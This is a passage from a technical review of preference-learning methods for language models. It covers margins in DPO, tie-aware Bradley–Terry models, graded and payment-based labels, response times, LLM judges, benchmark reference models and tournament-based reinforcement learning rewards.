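DPO-PoP treats the second gap as a fixed number during training, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by reversing its ranking of the weaker pair. It also limits the margin to between 0 and 10 and computes it from a slowly updated copy of the model, to keep the loss from exploding.

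The researchers built the comparisons in two ways. In the balanced version, every preference appears equally often as the stronger one, each time against a weaker preference. In the random version, they drew two preferences at random for each comparison. Only the stronger preference in each comparison trains the model, so the random version concentrates training on strong preferences. A preference stronger than 90% of the others trains the model about nine times as often as one stronger than 10%.

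The main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback and derived the comparisons from the data set's own scores. The table shows averages over six runs. Accuracy is how often the model's implicit rewards put two answers in the recorded order. For the third column, the reward model UltraRM compared the trained models' answers with those of ordinary DPO.

| Loss | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Accuracy on RewardBench | Win rate against ordinary DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted |
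|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | 75.5% | – | 11.7% |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 75.8% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Margin equal to the scored gap | 71.9% | 77.5% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| DPO-PoP, balanced | 80.0% | 76.7% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1% | 78.9% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

The balanced version was by far the best at picking the better answer in UltraFeedback pairs, but the random version wrote better answers. Chittepu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between discriminating and generating. The balanced version got more of the weak preferences right but did worse on the strong ones, and the researchers suspect it had fitted noise in the weak preferences. Its accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs was 69.8%, against 76.4% for the random version. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

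They support this explanation with a theorem about reward models that add up weighted features:

error rate ≤ average margin loss / log 2 + (2ΛR/n) × √(Σ 1/mᵢ²) + sampling term

Here n is the number of training pairs, mᵢ is the margin of pair i, and Λ and R limit the sizes of the weights and of the feature differences. Small margins make the second term large, and the balanced version has more small margins. But the theorem covers only test pairs from the same source as the training pairs, and the balanced version was more accurate on those. The theorem therefore can't explain why the balanced version did worse on pairs from other sources.

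The random version's advantage may simply come from longer training. Both versions of DPO-PoP used two comparisons for every original preference, so they trained for twice as many steps as the other methods. In a smaller experiment with 7,500 preferences, the random version beat ordinary DPO 57% of the time when it used one comparison per preference, and therefore trained for the same number of steps. A margin equal to the scored gap won 60%, and a margin of 1 for every pair won 56%. The random version's win rate rose to 71% with two comparisons per preference and 77% with four. The other methods might also have improved with longer training, but the experiment didn't test this.

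Extra emphasis on clear-cut pairs is probably not the whole explanation. A model trained with each pair's loss multiplied by its scored gap, without a margin, won only 53.7% of comparisons in the main experiment.

DPO-PoP needs only the order of two gaps, which reasonably answers the objection that raters can't supply accurate margins, but that order still has to be right. When Chittepu and colleagues reversed 10%, 30% or 50% of the strength labels, the win rates of both versions fell as more labels were reversed. However, the balanced version's accuracy on UltraFeedback rose slightly, even though labels reversed half the time contain no information about strength. Its high accuracy therefore seems to depend little on which preferences were labeled stronger.

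In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini compared the strengths of 5,000 preferences without seeing their scores. The random version beat ordinary DPO 65% of the time, against 58% for a margin equal to the scored gap, again with twice as much training. These experiments don't show whether people find such comparisons easier than marking a scale, because every strength label came from an AI system.

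## The case for asking raters how much better

A loss function can use the size of the gap between two answers only if somebody has measured or estimated it. A rater who sees the bleach answer next to the blotting answer knows at once that the difference is large, but a form with two buttons records only which answer they chose. Some researchers therefore ask raters for graded judgments, which record how much better the winner is, or infer the strength of a preference from how long the rater took.

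### Letting raters declare a tie

The smallest change is a third button for answers that seem equally good. The Bradley–Terry model has no place for that verdict, but statisticians have long had two extensions that do. Write "gap" for the first answer's reward minus the second's. In 1967, Rao and Kupper assumed that raters can't perceive a difference below some threshold and call such pairs ties:

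P(first wins) = σ(gap − log ν)

P(second wins) = σ(−gap − log ν)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) × P(first wins) × P(second wins)

In 1970, Davidson kept the Bradley–Terry odds between a win and a loss, and made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

P(first wins) = e^gap / (e^gap + 1 + 2ν e^(gap/2))

P(tie) = 2ν e^(gap/2) / (e^gap + 1 + 2ν e^(gap/2))

The number ν sets how readily raters declare ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses 3 for the Rao–Kupper formula and 1 for Davidson's, so that two equal answers tie half the time. The table applies these values to the wine stain example, with true gaps of 0.4 between C and B and 4 between B and A.

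| Pair | Formula | Better answer wins | Tie | Worse answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and B | Rao–Kupper | 33.2% | 48.5% | 18.3% |
| C and B | Davidson | 30.2% | 49.5% | 20.3% |
| B and A | Rao–Kupper | 94.8% | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| B and A | Davidson | 77.6% | 21.0% | 1.4% |

With these settings, Davidson's formula has a fifth of raters calling bleach and blotting equally good, which seems far too many.

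When one answer is clearly better, a tie suggests that the gap is smaller, though less strongly than a vote for the worse answer does. With two buttons, 1.8% of the votes on A and B go to the worse answer. With a third button for ties, 5.2% of the votes are ties or votes for the worse answer under the Rao–Kupper formula, so votes provide evidence about the size of the gap more often. The Fisher information of one vote rises from 0.018 to 0.049. For two equal answers, it rises only from 0.25 to 0.28.

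This calculation assumes that raters without a tie button would still find the better answer as often as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume instead that raters who see no difference toss a coin. They prove that a reward model trained on those votes underestimates the gap:

estimated gap = true gap − log [ (1 + ν² + 2ν e^(−gap)) / (2ν + (1 + ν²) e^(−gap)) ]

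When ν is 3, a gap of 4 shrinks to 3.5 and a gap of 0.4 shrinks to 0.3. The reduction never exceeds 0.51, but it removes about a quarter of a small gap.

In some pairs from real data, the two answers do seem about equally good. In one from Anthropic's collection, a user wants a running routine. One answer asks what kind of running the user wants to do, and the other asks what kind of programme. Wang, Zheng and colleagues scored both answers with ten reward models they had trained, and the average gap between the scores was 0.003.

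### What ties add to DPO

For a pair with a winner, the Rao–Kupper version of DPO has the loss −log σ(predicted gap − log ν). When ν is 3, this is ordinary DPO with a margin of 1.1 on every such pair. For a tie, the loss is lowest when the predicted gap is zero, so training on ties shrinks the gap whichever answer it favors. This limits how large the gaps grow, which a margin alone does not do.

Chen and colleagues tested both formulas on translation and summarization. For translation, a model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them against a human translation. The best and worst formed a clear-cut pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. The Chinese–English data contained about 16,000 pairs of each kind. For summarization, the researchers counted a pair as tied if the two summaries had a small gap in implicit reward under an earlier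 DPO model.

When they gave the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring answer as the winner, performance fell at almost every distance from the starting model. The two versions that allow for ties avoided that drop. Their translations and summaries were about as good as those from ordinary DPO trained on the clear-cut pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the starting model.

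Training on ties also made the predicted gaps more sensible. On new tied pairs of translations, the model trained only on clear-cut pairs predicted gaps with a standard deviation of 13.2 when β was 0.1, so it predicted with near certainty which of two equally good translations was better. The Rao–Kupper version cut the standard deviation to 1.3 and recognised 72% of the tied pairs as ties, up from 33%, but it recognised only 75% of the clear-cut pairs, down from 87%. These experiments test what a model can do with ties, but they don't show how well people would declare them, because no rater marked a pair as a tie.

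### Labels between a win and a loss

A rating interface with three buttons can naturally be extended to five or seven. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) turns each verdict into a number Z from 0 to 1. A win for the first answer is 1, a tie is 0.5 and "slightly better" might be 0.8. The reward model then learns to predict Z with the same loss that Wang, Zheng and colleagues used for soft labels, but here the number comes from the rater.

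The method assumes that Z, averaged over raters, equals the share of people who prefer the first answer. Suppose that share is 80%. With two levels, the label is 1 for 80% of raters and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.16. With three levels, 60% of raters could say "better" (1) and 40% "tie" (0.5). The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. With a level at exactly 0.8, every rater could give the same label, and the variance would be zero. A theorem in the paper shows that, in general, finer levels that keep the same average give a reward model less noise to fit.

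Clear-cut pairs also benefit. For an answer that 98% of people prefer, 90% of the labels could be 1 and the rest 0.8. Their variance is 0.0036, compared with 0.0196 for plain verdicts, so a developer could estimate the win rate just as precisely with less than a fifth of the votes.

People may not use the words this way. A rater who marks bleach as "much worse" is probably thinking of the ruined jumper, not estimating how many other people would agree. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest writing the percentages into the instructions, so that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer. They did not test this with people. In their experiments, a 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied the probabilities, and a program turned these into labels that met the assumption exactly. The table shows how accurate two small reward models became on new pairs from the same source and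 on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama-3.2-1B, same source | Llama-3.2-1B, RewardBench | Gemma-2-2B, same source | Gemma-2-2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Finer labels hardly mattered on familiar material but helped a good deal on RewardBench. Most of that gain came from adding a tie option, since going from three levels to five added 0.8 points for one model and nothing for the other.

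A second experiment varied the share of ties in a training set of 32,768 pairs. Each tie replaced a pair with a winner, so the amount of data stayed the same.

| Share of ties | Llama, same source | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same source | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
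| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

Training only on ties makes the reward model useless, because it can reach the lowest possible loss by giving every answer the same score. Including some ties helped on pairs from the same source, but results on RewardBench were mixed. The clearest benefit was in the sizes of the gaps between scores, which were much too large in both models without ties. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, the loss measured against the large model's probabilities fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma.

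### Seven levels and a scaled loss

By October 2024, raters at several companies were already marking how strongly they preferred one answer, as Meta's did on a four-level scale for Llama 2. That month, Nvidia published a data set that let outsiders compare ways of using such marks. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) describe a scale with three strengths in each direction, "slightly better", "better" and "much better", and a separate option for pairs in which neither answer is valid. They left out a tie so that raters would have to choose and would look harder for small differences. Leaving it out makes sense if undecided raters still have some idea which answer is better, but does harm if they choose at random.

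Three to five raters judged most pairs. Their agreement was 0.489 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements most, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then kept the three most similar verdicts on each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those were far apart, which raised agreement to 0.843. Dropping the near-ties, the 22% of pairs whose average verdict rounded to zero, raised it to 0.878. Much of this increase comes simply from discarding disagreement, so 0.489 is the better guide to how well people can grade a preference. The researchers also left the near-ties out of the training data, although raters had been forced to pick a winner in each.

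With 6,766 training pairs, the researchers compared the plain Bradley–Terry loss, Llama 2's loss with a margin, and a new scaled loss:

loss = −m log σ(predicted gap)

Here m is 1, 2 or 3, depending on the marked strength. The scaled loss has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times. At a predicted gap of 4, that pair's weight is 3 × 0.018, or 0.054, far below the 0.27 that a margin of 3 produces. Scaling the loss also distorts the gap less than adding a margin does. If everyone marks the same strength, the best estimate doesn't change. If the majority always marks 3 and the dissenters always mark 1, the estimate rises by log 3, from 4 to 5.1, whereas a margin of 3 on every verdict raises it to about 7.

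| Loss | RewardBench, trained from scratch | RewardBench, starting from a model of helpfulness ratings | DPO version, AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | DPO version, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5% | 92.7% | 40.4% | 52.8% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% | 41.1% | 52.6% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% | 41.0% | 52.9% |

The scaled loss gave the best reward models, and a refined version ranked first of more than 140 models on RewardBench on 1 October 2024. Language models trained with DPO scored too similarly under the three losses to tell them apart, given standard errors of about 1.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. Reinforcement learning with the refined reward model reached 57.6% and 85.0% on the same two tests, so the training method mattered far more than how the loss used the strength of raters' preferences.

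Later work has not settled which loss is better. In a 2025 experiment, Chittepu and colleagues also multiplied each pair's loss by its scored gap, which did worse than using the gap as a margin.

### Why order can't settle trade-offs between prompts

All the methods so far use graded judgments to learn more efficiently what many plain verdicts would eventually reveal. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that no number of plain verdicts can supply some of the information that's needed. They prove that no training method can always pick the best model if it sees only which of two answers to a prompt is better.

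Two prompts are enough to show why it helps to ask raters how much better an answer is. Suppose one user asks how to remove a wine stain and another asks for a thank-you note. Model 1 recommends blotting and writes a clumsy note. Model 2 recommends bleach and writes a graceful one. Raters prefer Model 1 on the first prompt and Model 2 on the second.

If saving the jumper is worth 4 and the better note is worth 0.4, Model 1 is ahead by 3.6. If the developer sells greeting cards and the values are swapped, Model 2 is ahead by 3.6. The comparisons are identical in both cases, so any method that relies only on them must choose the same model both times, and one of those choices is wrong.

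The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of the gap between two answers from how often one beats the other. Whitfill and Slocum argue that this win rate measures how easily people see a difference, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. An answer with an obvious spelling mistake loses almost every time to the same answer without it, and dangerous medical advice loses almost every time to sound advice. The model would estimate the two gaps to be about the same size, even with unlimited votes.

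This objection is more fundamental than the shortage of information in one-sided votes, but the theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. A rater could instead compare the two models' answers to both prompts together, and so show which model they prefer overall without giving a number. Asking which of two preferences is stronger, as Chittepu and colleagues propose, also gets around the theorem. With both remedies, however, the number of possible combinations grows very quickly.

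The trade-offs are common. During one DPO run, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples. The average fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

### Asking what raters would pay

Their own remedy comes from economics. They ask raters how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, whereas a rating of 5 doesn't mean five times as much as a rating of 1. Money is also a familiar scale. Because some people name larger sums than others, the method divides each rater's figures by their standard deviation. Training then minimises

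loss = (predicted gap − payment)²

This is IPO's squared error with the rater's own figure in place of the fixed target of ½. A second theorem shows that with payments for every pair of answers, reinforcement learning on the resulting rewards always finds the best model. The theorem assumes that the payments are accurate and that a dollar is worth the same at any level of spending.

Five raters made more than 25,000 judgments on conversations from Anthropic's collection and Chatbot Arena. They reported that naming a payment took roughly 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. One pair had a high payment, 6.34 on the adjusted scale. The user had asked about common data structures, and the worse answer was only a spreadsheet error code. Another pair had a low payment, 0.13. Both answers explained "nuclear family" correctly, and one was more formal.

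The most direct test used two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a rater to judge the models as wholes. Raters compared the answers, named their payments and then chose the model they preferred overall. Training on payments picked the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO picked it in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, payments were right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. (Both count as right when the rater had no preference between the models.)

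The advantage was smaller in ordinary training. The table compares two versions of Mistral-7B trained on the same human data, one with DPO and one with payments. The first four rows show how often each favoured the answer raters preferred.

| Measure | DPO | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| All held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
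| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on payments shifted the model from style to substance, consistent with the argument, but barely changed how many pairs it got right. The paper describes the Arena-Hard result as almost 55% more wins, but this is a difference of 2.1 percentage points between two weak models.

The gain was larger in a simulation where a reward model supplied the exact reward gap for every pair. Training on those gaps reached a 50% higher average reward than DPO, and it did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. This shows the benefit of knowing the gaps perfectly, which no real rater can do.

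The human data involved no real payments, and people often name sums they would never pay. If each rater exaggerates every sum by the same factor, dividing by the standard deviation removes the error. The division doesn't help if people exaggerate more for some kinds of improvement, such as avoiding a rude answer, than for others. It also gives a rater who truly cares little about any of the answers as much influence as one who cares a great deal.

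### Measuring how long raters take

How quickly raters choose may show how strong their preference is without any extra question, because people choose faster when the options differ more. Psychologists have found this even when people only have to say which of two numbers is larger. A common explanation is that the brain gathers evidence until the evidence clearly favours one option, which takes longer when the options are similar.

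*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses response times to recover information that votes alone don't show. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer C to answer B by 1 point, while 40% prefer B to C by 3 points. C wins the vote, but B is better on average by 0.6 points. The Bradley–Terry model can't detect this because it assumes that the noise has the same symmetric shape for every pair. Response times can reveal it because the people who strongly prefer B should answer quickly.

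Their test for whether C really has the higher average value is

(1 − p) × F_B(t) ≤ p × F_C(t), for every time t

where p is C's share of the votes, and F_B(t) and F_C(t) are the shares of B's and C's voters who have answered by time t. In other words, C must have at least as many votes as B at every moment while the votes come in. If 30 of the first 40 votes go to B and C only catches up later, C's majority doesn't show that it is better on average.

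Response times can also rank two answers that nobody has compared. If a rater takes a long time to choose C over B and very little time to choose C over A, then C's lead over B is smaller than its lead over A, so B is better than A. With noisy raters, the proof requires the whole distribution of response times for each pair. A developer usually has only one vote and one time for each pair, and the rater may have been slow because the answer was long or because they were interrupted.

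Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, therefore use only the order of the times, and only within groups where they are comparable, such as the votes of a single rater. The method sorts a group's verdicts from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to put the predicted gaps in the same order. For two verdicts, the loss is the negative logarithm of

[ e^(fast gap) / (e^(fast gap) + e^(slow gap) + 1) ] × [ e^(slow gap) / (e^(slow gap) + 1) ]

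The 1 in each denominator stands for a gap of zero and keeps the model from putting the losing answer ahead. If the fast verdict has a predicted gap of 4 and the slow one 0.4, the probability is 0.57. Swapping the gaps lowers it to 0.026, even though both winners are still ahead. A group with a single verdict has the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so developers can mix timed and untimed votes.

In simulations with raters of different speeds, the method matched the accuracy of the ordinary loss using 61% to 83% of the data. Much of that advantage disappeared when the method didn't take into account which rater had cast each vote.

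Real response times worked poorly. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a data set of 227 people's judgments on pairs of answers, with four verdicts per pair. The raters also had to mark the strength of their preference, rate several qualities and justify their choice, so the recorded times covered much more than the decision. Using the raters' own marks of "slight" or "clear" preference improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points over the ordinary loss, which could easily be chance. Ranking pairs by how many of the four raters agreed improved it by 3.0 points, and matched the ordinary loss with about 30% fewer pairs. Counting votes, the oldest measure of strength, thus worked best, but it requires several raters per pair, which the other methods were meant to avoid.

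### When comparing beats scoring

AI developers settled on plain comparisons because people use rating scales differently and their numbers are noisy. The strongest evidence on that point comes from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, which reports seven tasks run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small jobs for pay. About half of the 100 workers on each task compared items, and the rest gave each item a number, which the researchers then turned into comparisons.

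| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors from scores | Time when comparing | Time when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Counts of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitches of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising slogans | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
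| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so for them the table shows how often workers disagreed. Comparing was faster than scoring in every task and usually more accurate. If people compared items by privately scoring each one and subtracting, both methods would produce about the same errors, so people apparently compare in a different way.

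*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* states how small the noise in comparisons must be for them to give better estimates than scores. Write s_compare and s_score for the standard deviations of the noise in the two kinds of judgment, and κ for p(1 − p) when the best item meets the worst. Comparing is certain to have the smaller worst-case error if

5 × s_compare² / κ² < s_score²

The condition depends on the gap in quality between the best and worst items, but not on the number of items or judgments, provided there are enough judgments spread evenly over the items or pairs. The gap matters through the same p(1 − p) that makes one-sided votes uninformative. If the best item beats the worst 98% of the time, the noise in comparisons has to be less than about a hundredth of the noise in scores. This requirement is far stricter than necessary because the proof uses loose bounds.

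In practice, comparisons catch up with scores much sooner. The researchers estimated the true values from five workers' answers on three of the tasks. Comparisons gave about half the squared error of scores for distances and somewhat less for piano notes. The two methods had about equal error for spelling mistakes, where comparing was hardly more accurate. Comparisons put the items in a better order on all three tasks. Scores are therefore most competitive when a developer needs the sizes of the gaps, which advocates of graded judgments also want to measure.

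These experiments are evidence against scoring each answer separately. Graded judgments are less prone to the problem, because a rater who marks B as "much better" than A is still comparing the two. In Nvidia's data, raters had also scored every answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. Wang and colleagues found that when two answers had the same score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

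The 2014 paper advises developers to choose between the two formats by trying both on a small sample with known answers and measuring the noise. That is easy for circles and spelling mistakes, but it can't be done for two good essays, because nobody knows how much better one is than the other.

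## The case for comparing strong answers directly with each other

Some researchers would still ask raters only which answer is better, but would change which answers are compared. They argue that comparisons reveal little mainly because developers so often compare a strong answer with a weak or fixed opponent. The earlier calculation supports this argument in principle, since 27 direct votes can rank two strong answers, while ranking them through votes against a weak answer takes about 17,000. In practice, the case also depends on how well language models judge answers, because they are the raters in nearly all the recent experiments.

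### Choosing an opponent for a benchmark

Comparing 22 models with one another takes 231 pairings. Popular benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval instead compare every model with a single reference model, which would take only 21. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of reference model matters. They had five judges compare all 231 pairs on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard, for a total of 866,250 judgments. Then they checked how closely the ranking from each reference model matched the ranking from all the pairs.

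The study measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair the same way and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. τ forms an inverted U when plotted against the strength of the reference model. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, τ was 0.96 for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-strength reference, 0.82 for o3, the strongest, and 0.83 for Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest. All five judges produced their worst ranking with o3 as the reference. The results for Llama 4 Maverick varied more, reaching 0.92 with one judge.

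o3 beat all 21 rivals on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Every rival lost on those prompts, so the losses alone can't put the rivals in order. The judges also marked whether each win was slight or clear, which saved some of the information. Even so, two rivals received different verdicts against o3 only 45% of the time, compared with 61% against the most informative reference, o3 Mini. If the judges had recorded only wins, ties and losses, at most a third of the prompts could have separated any two rivals of o3.

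The Bradley–Terry model shows what a reference model changes. Suppose models a and b answer the same prompt and beat the reference with chances pₐ and p_b, independently of each other. If exactly one of them wins, the odds that it is a are

pₐ(1 − p_b) / [p_b(1 − pₐ)] = e^(rₐ − r_b)

The reference model's reward cancels, so the odds are the same as in a direct comparison of a and b. The reference model therefore affects only how often a prompt separates the two, with one beating the reference and the other losing to it. If each model beats the reference with probability p, this happens on 2p(1 − p) of prompts, which is at most 50% and only about 4% when p is 0.98.

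A benchmark that compares two models through a reference model needs more prompts, because only the prompts that separate the two competitors count towards the roughly 617 votes needed to establish a 55% advantage. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that it would need 1,012 prompts with o3 Mini as the reference and 1,372 with o3, but Arena-Hard has 750. Using the strength of each win lowers the requirement for an average reference model from 1,143 prompts to 930, which is still more than Arena-Hard has. A 60% advantage takes only 251 to 341 prompts, so Arena-Hard can separate models that differ clearly but not close competitors. If there were no ties, comparing the two models directly would take 617 prompts for the 55% advantage, with one judgment on each prompt instead of two.

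The study gives weaker support to the idea that direct comparison produces a truer ranking. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking from all pairs correlated with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena at a τ of only 0.495, compared with an average of 0.480 for rankings that used a single reference model. Six of the 22 reference models gave a higher τ than all pairs did. Comparing every pair mainly avoided the risk of choosing a bad reference model, such as o3, which gave 0.324.

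Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs when there are up to three models, and otherwise comparing each model with a reference of middling strength. Testing candidate references on ten prompts was enough to identify the least informative ones. The reference should be middling relative to the models being compared, so a benchmark of strong models needs a strong reference.

### Scoring answers separately or side by side

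A developer could have an LLM judge score each answer separately instead of comparing it with another. People's separate scores are noisy, and LLM judges also give many answers the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and 67% of the pairs tied.

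To measure how useful the scores were for picking the best answer, Landesberg calculated

recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − average quality) / (best quality − average quality)

Recovery is 0% for random choice and 100% for perfect choice. GPT-5's scores had a recovery of 21%, although their correlation with the quality labels was a respectable 0.47. Much of that correlation came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were poor. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27.

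Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare answers directly and tested both methods on the same 7,000 pairs.

| Measure | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when the judge chose a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct, counting a tie as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from breaking ties. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 had scored both answers equally although the quality labels favoured one. When it compared these answers side by side, it chose a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of those cases. It could therefore detect differences that its scores did not show. Its accuracy across all the pairs rose with the gap between the answers, from 66.3% for small gaps to 94.1% for large ones. The overall recovery is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs set an ordinary answer against a deliberately unhelpful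 one.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) found a similar pattern when two judges, Flash-Lite and the stronger Flash, assessed descriptions of a lander's flight. Flash ranked the descriptions more accurately than Flash-Lite but scored them less accurately, because its scores clustered at the extremes, with 731 descriptions getting a 9 and 274 getting a 0. Half of the pairs tied on Flash's scores, compared with 2.7% on its rankings. But on near-ties, every format was close to chance. Direct comparison recovers distinctions that a judge's scores hide, but only those the judge is able to make.

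The advantage is doubtful when a judge has to choose among four answers. In one test, Landesberg combined the available comparisons for each prompt, and recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%, but only 0.02% of the prompts had all six possible comparisons. A stricter test, in which the judge made all six, gave the opposite result.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, all six comparisons | Recovery, four of the six |
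|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The six comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens as the four scores. These samples are small, and chance probably explains why four comparisons did better than six. GPT-5's separate scores also reached 80% recovery here, against 21% in the main test, so the two tests are hard to reconcile. They show at least that a developer can't assume an advantage on pairs will carry over to larger groups.

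Using a better judge may matter as much as using a better format. On another 500 prompts, when judges only scored answers separately, recovery ranged from 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2.

### Turning a tournament into rewards

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, use direct comparisons during reinforcement learning. Their tasks, such as planning a trip or writing a research report, have no single correct answer that a program could check. In the usual method, GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, a judge scores each one, and training uses each answer's advantage:

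advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. As the model improves, its answers become more alike and most of them are good, so their scores fall in a narrower range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. The judge's random errors don't shrink as that range narrows.

Suppose the real differences in a group have a standard deviation of 0.10 early in training and 0.02 later, while the judge's errors stay at 0.03. Real differences account for 92% of the variance in the scores at first, but only 31% later. Dividing the scores by their smaller spread later in training also amplifies the errors. An error of 0.03 changes an answer's advantage by about 0.29 early in training and by 0.83 later, so the updates remain as large as before but mostly reflect noise.

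ArenaRL replaces the scores with ranks from a seeded knockout tournament:

1. The model writes one answer by choosing the most probable token at every step, and N − 1 more by random sampling.
2. The judge compares each sampled answer with the first one. These N − 1 comparisons give every answer a provisional rank, or seed.
3. The answers enter a knockout bracket in which the top seed meets the bottom seed, and so on. This takes another N − 1 comparisons.
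4. Answers that survive longer rank higher. Their average scores from earlier matches separate answers that lost in the same round.
5. The best answer gets rank 0 and the worst gets rank N − 1. Each rank becomes a reward, and training then calculates the advantages as before.

reward = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

With eight answers, the rewards run from 1 to 0 in steps of one seventh, and the advantages run from about +1.5 to −1.5. The judge's input includes each answer's reasoning and tool use as well as the final text. The judge also compares each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the answer shown first.

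Without seeding, two excellent answers could be paired in the first round, and the loser would get a low rank. Comparing every pair would avoid this, but for 16 answers it takes 120 comparisons instead of 30. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each of five comparison formats, using groups of eight answers, and measured how often its travel plans beat baseline plans. Before reinforcement learning, the win rate was 16.4%.

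| Format | Comparisons per group | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer against one reference answer | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

Comparing each answer with a fixed opponent gave the worst result, which is consistent with the argument for direct comparison, but this method also used the fewest comparisons. The seeded knockout did almost as well as comparing every pair, with half as many comparisons.

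With groups of 16, ArenaRL's win rate rose to 41.8%, against 16.4% for GRPO and 17.2% for a variant called GSPO. This comparison overstates the benefit of tournaments, because the judge saw only the final answers for GRPO and GSPO. A later paper, *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), provides a cleaner test by including Pref-GRPO, which compares every pair of final answers and ignores the reasoning behind them. Pref-GRPO reached 32.2%, about twice GRPO's win rate, so comparing answers apparently helps a lot even when the judge doesn't see the reasoning. Writing-Zero, which compares each answer with a randomly chosen one, reached 25.8%.

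Two judges produced all these win rates, and one of them, Qwen3-Max, also supplied the training verdicts. The model may have learned that judge's preferences. In a check on travel plans and research reports, the judges agreed with human verdicts 73.9% of the time. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses tournaments in a similar way for long-form writing.

ArenaFlow keeps the tournament and the ranks, but asks the judge for more than a winner. The judge also names the steps that decided each match, and training gives those steps extra credit if the answer ranked above average:

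step advantage = advantage + max(advantage, 0) × step credit

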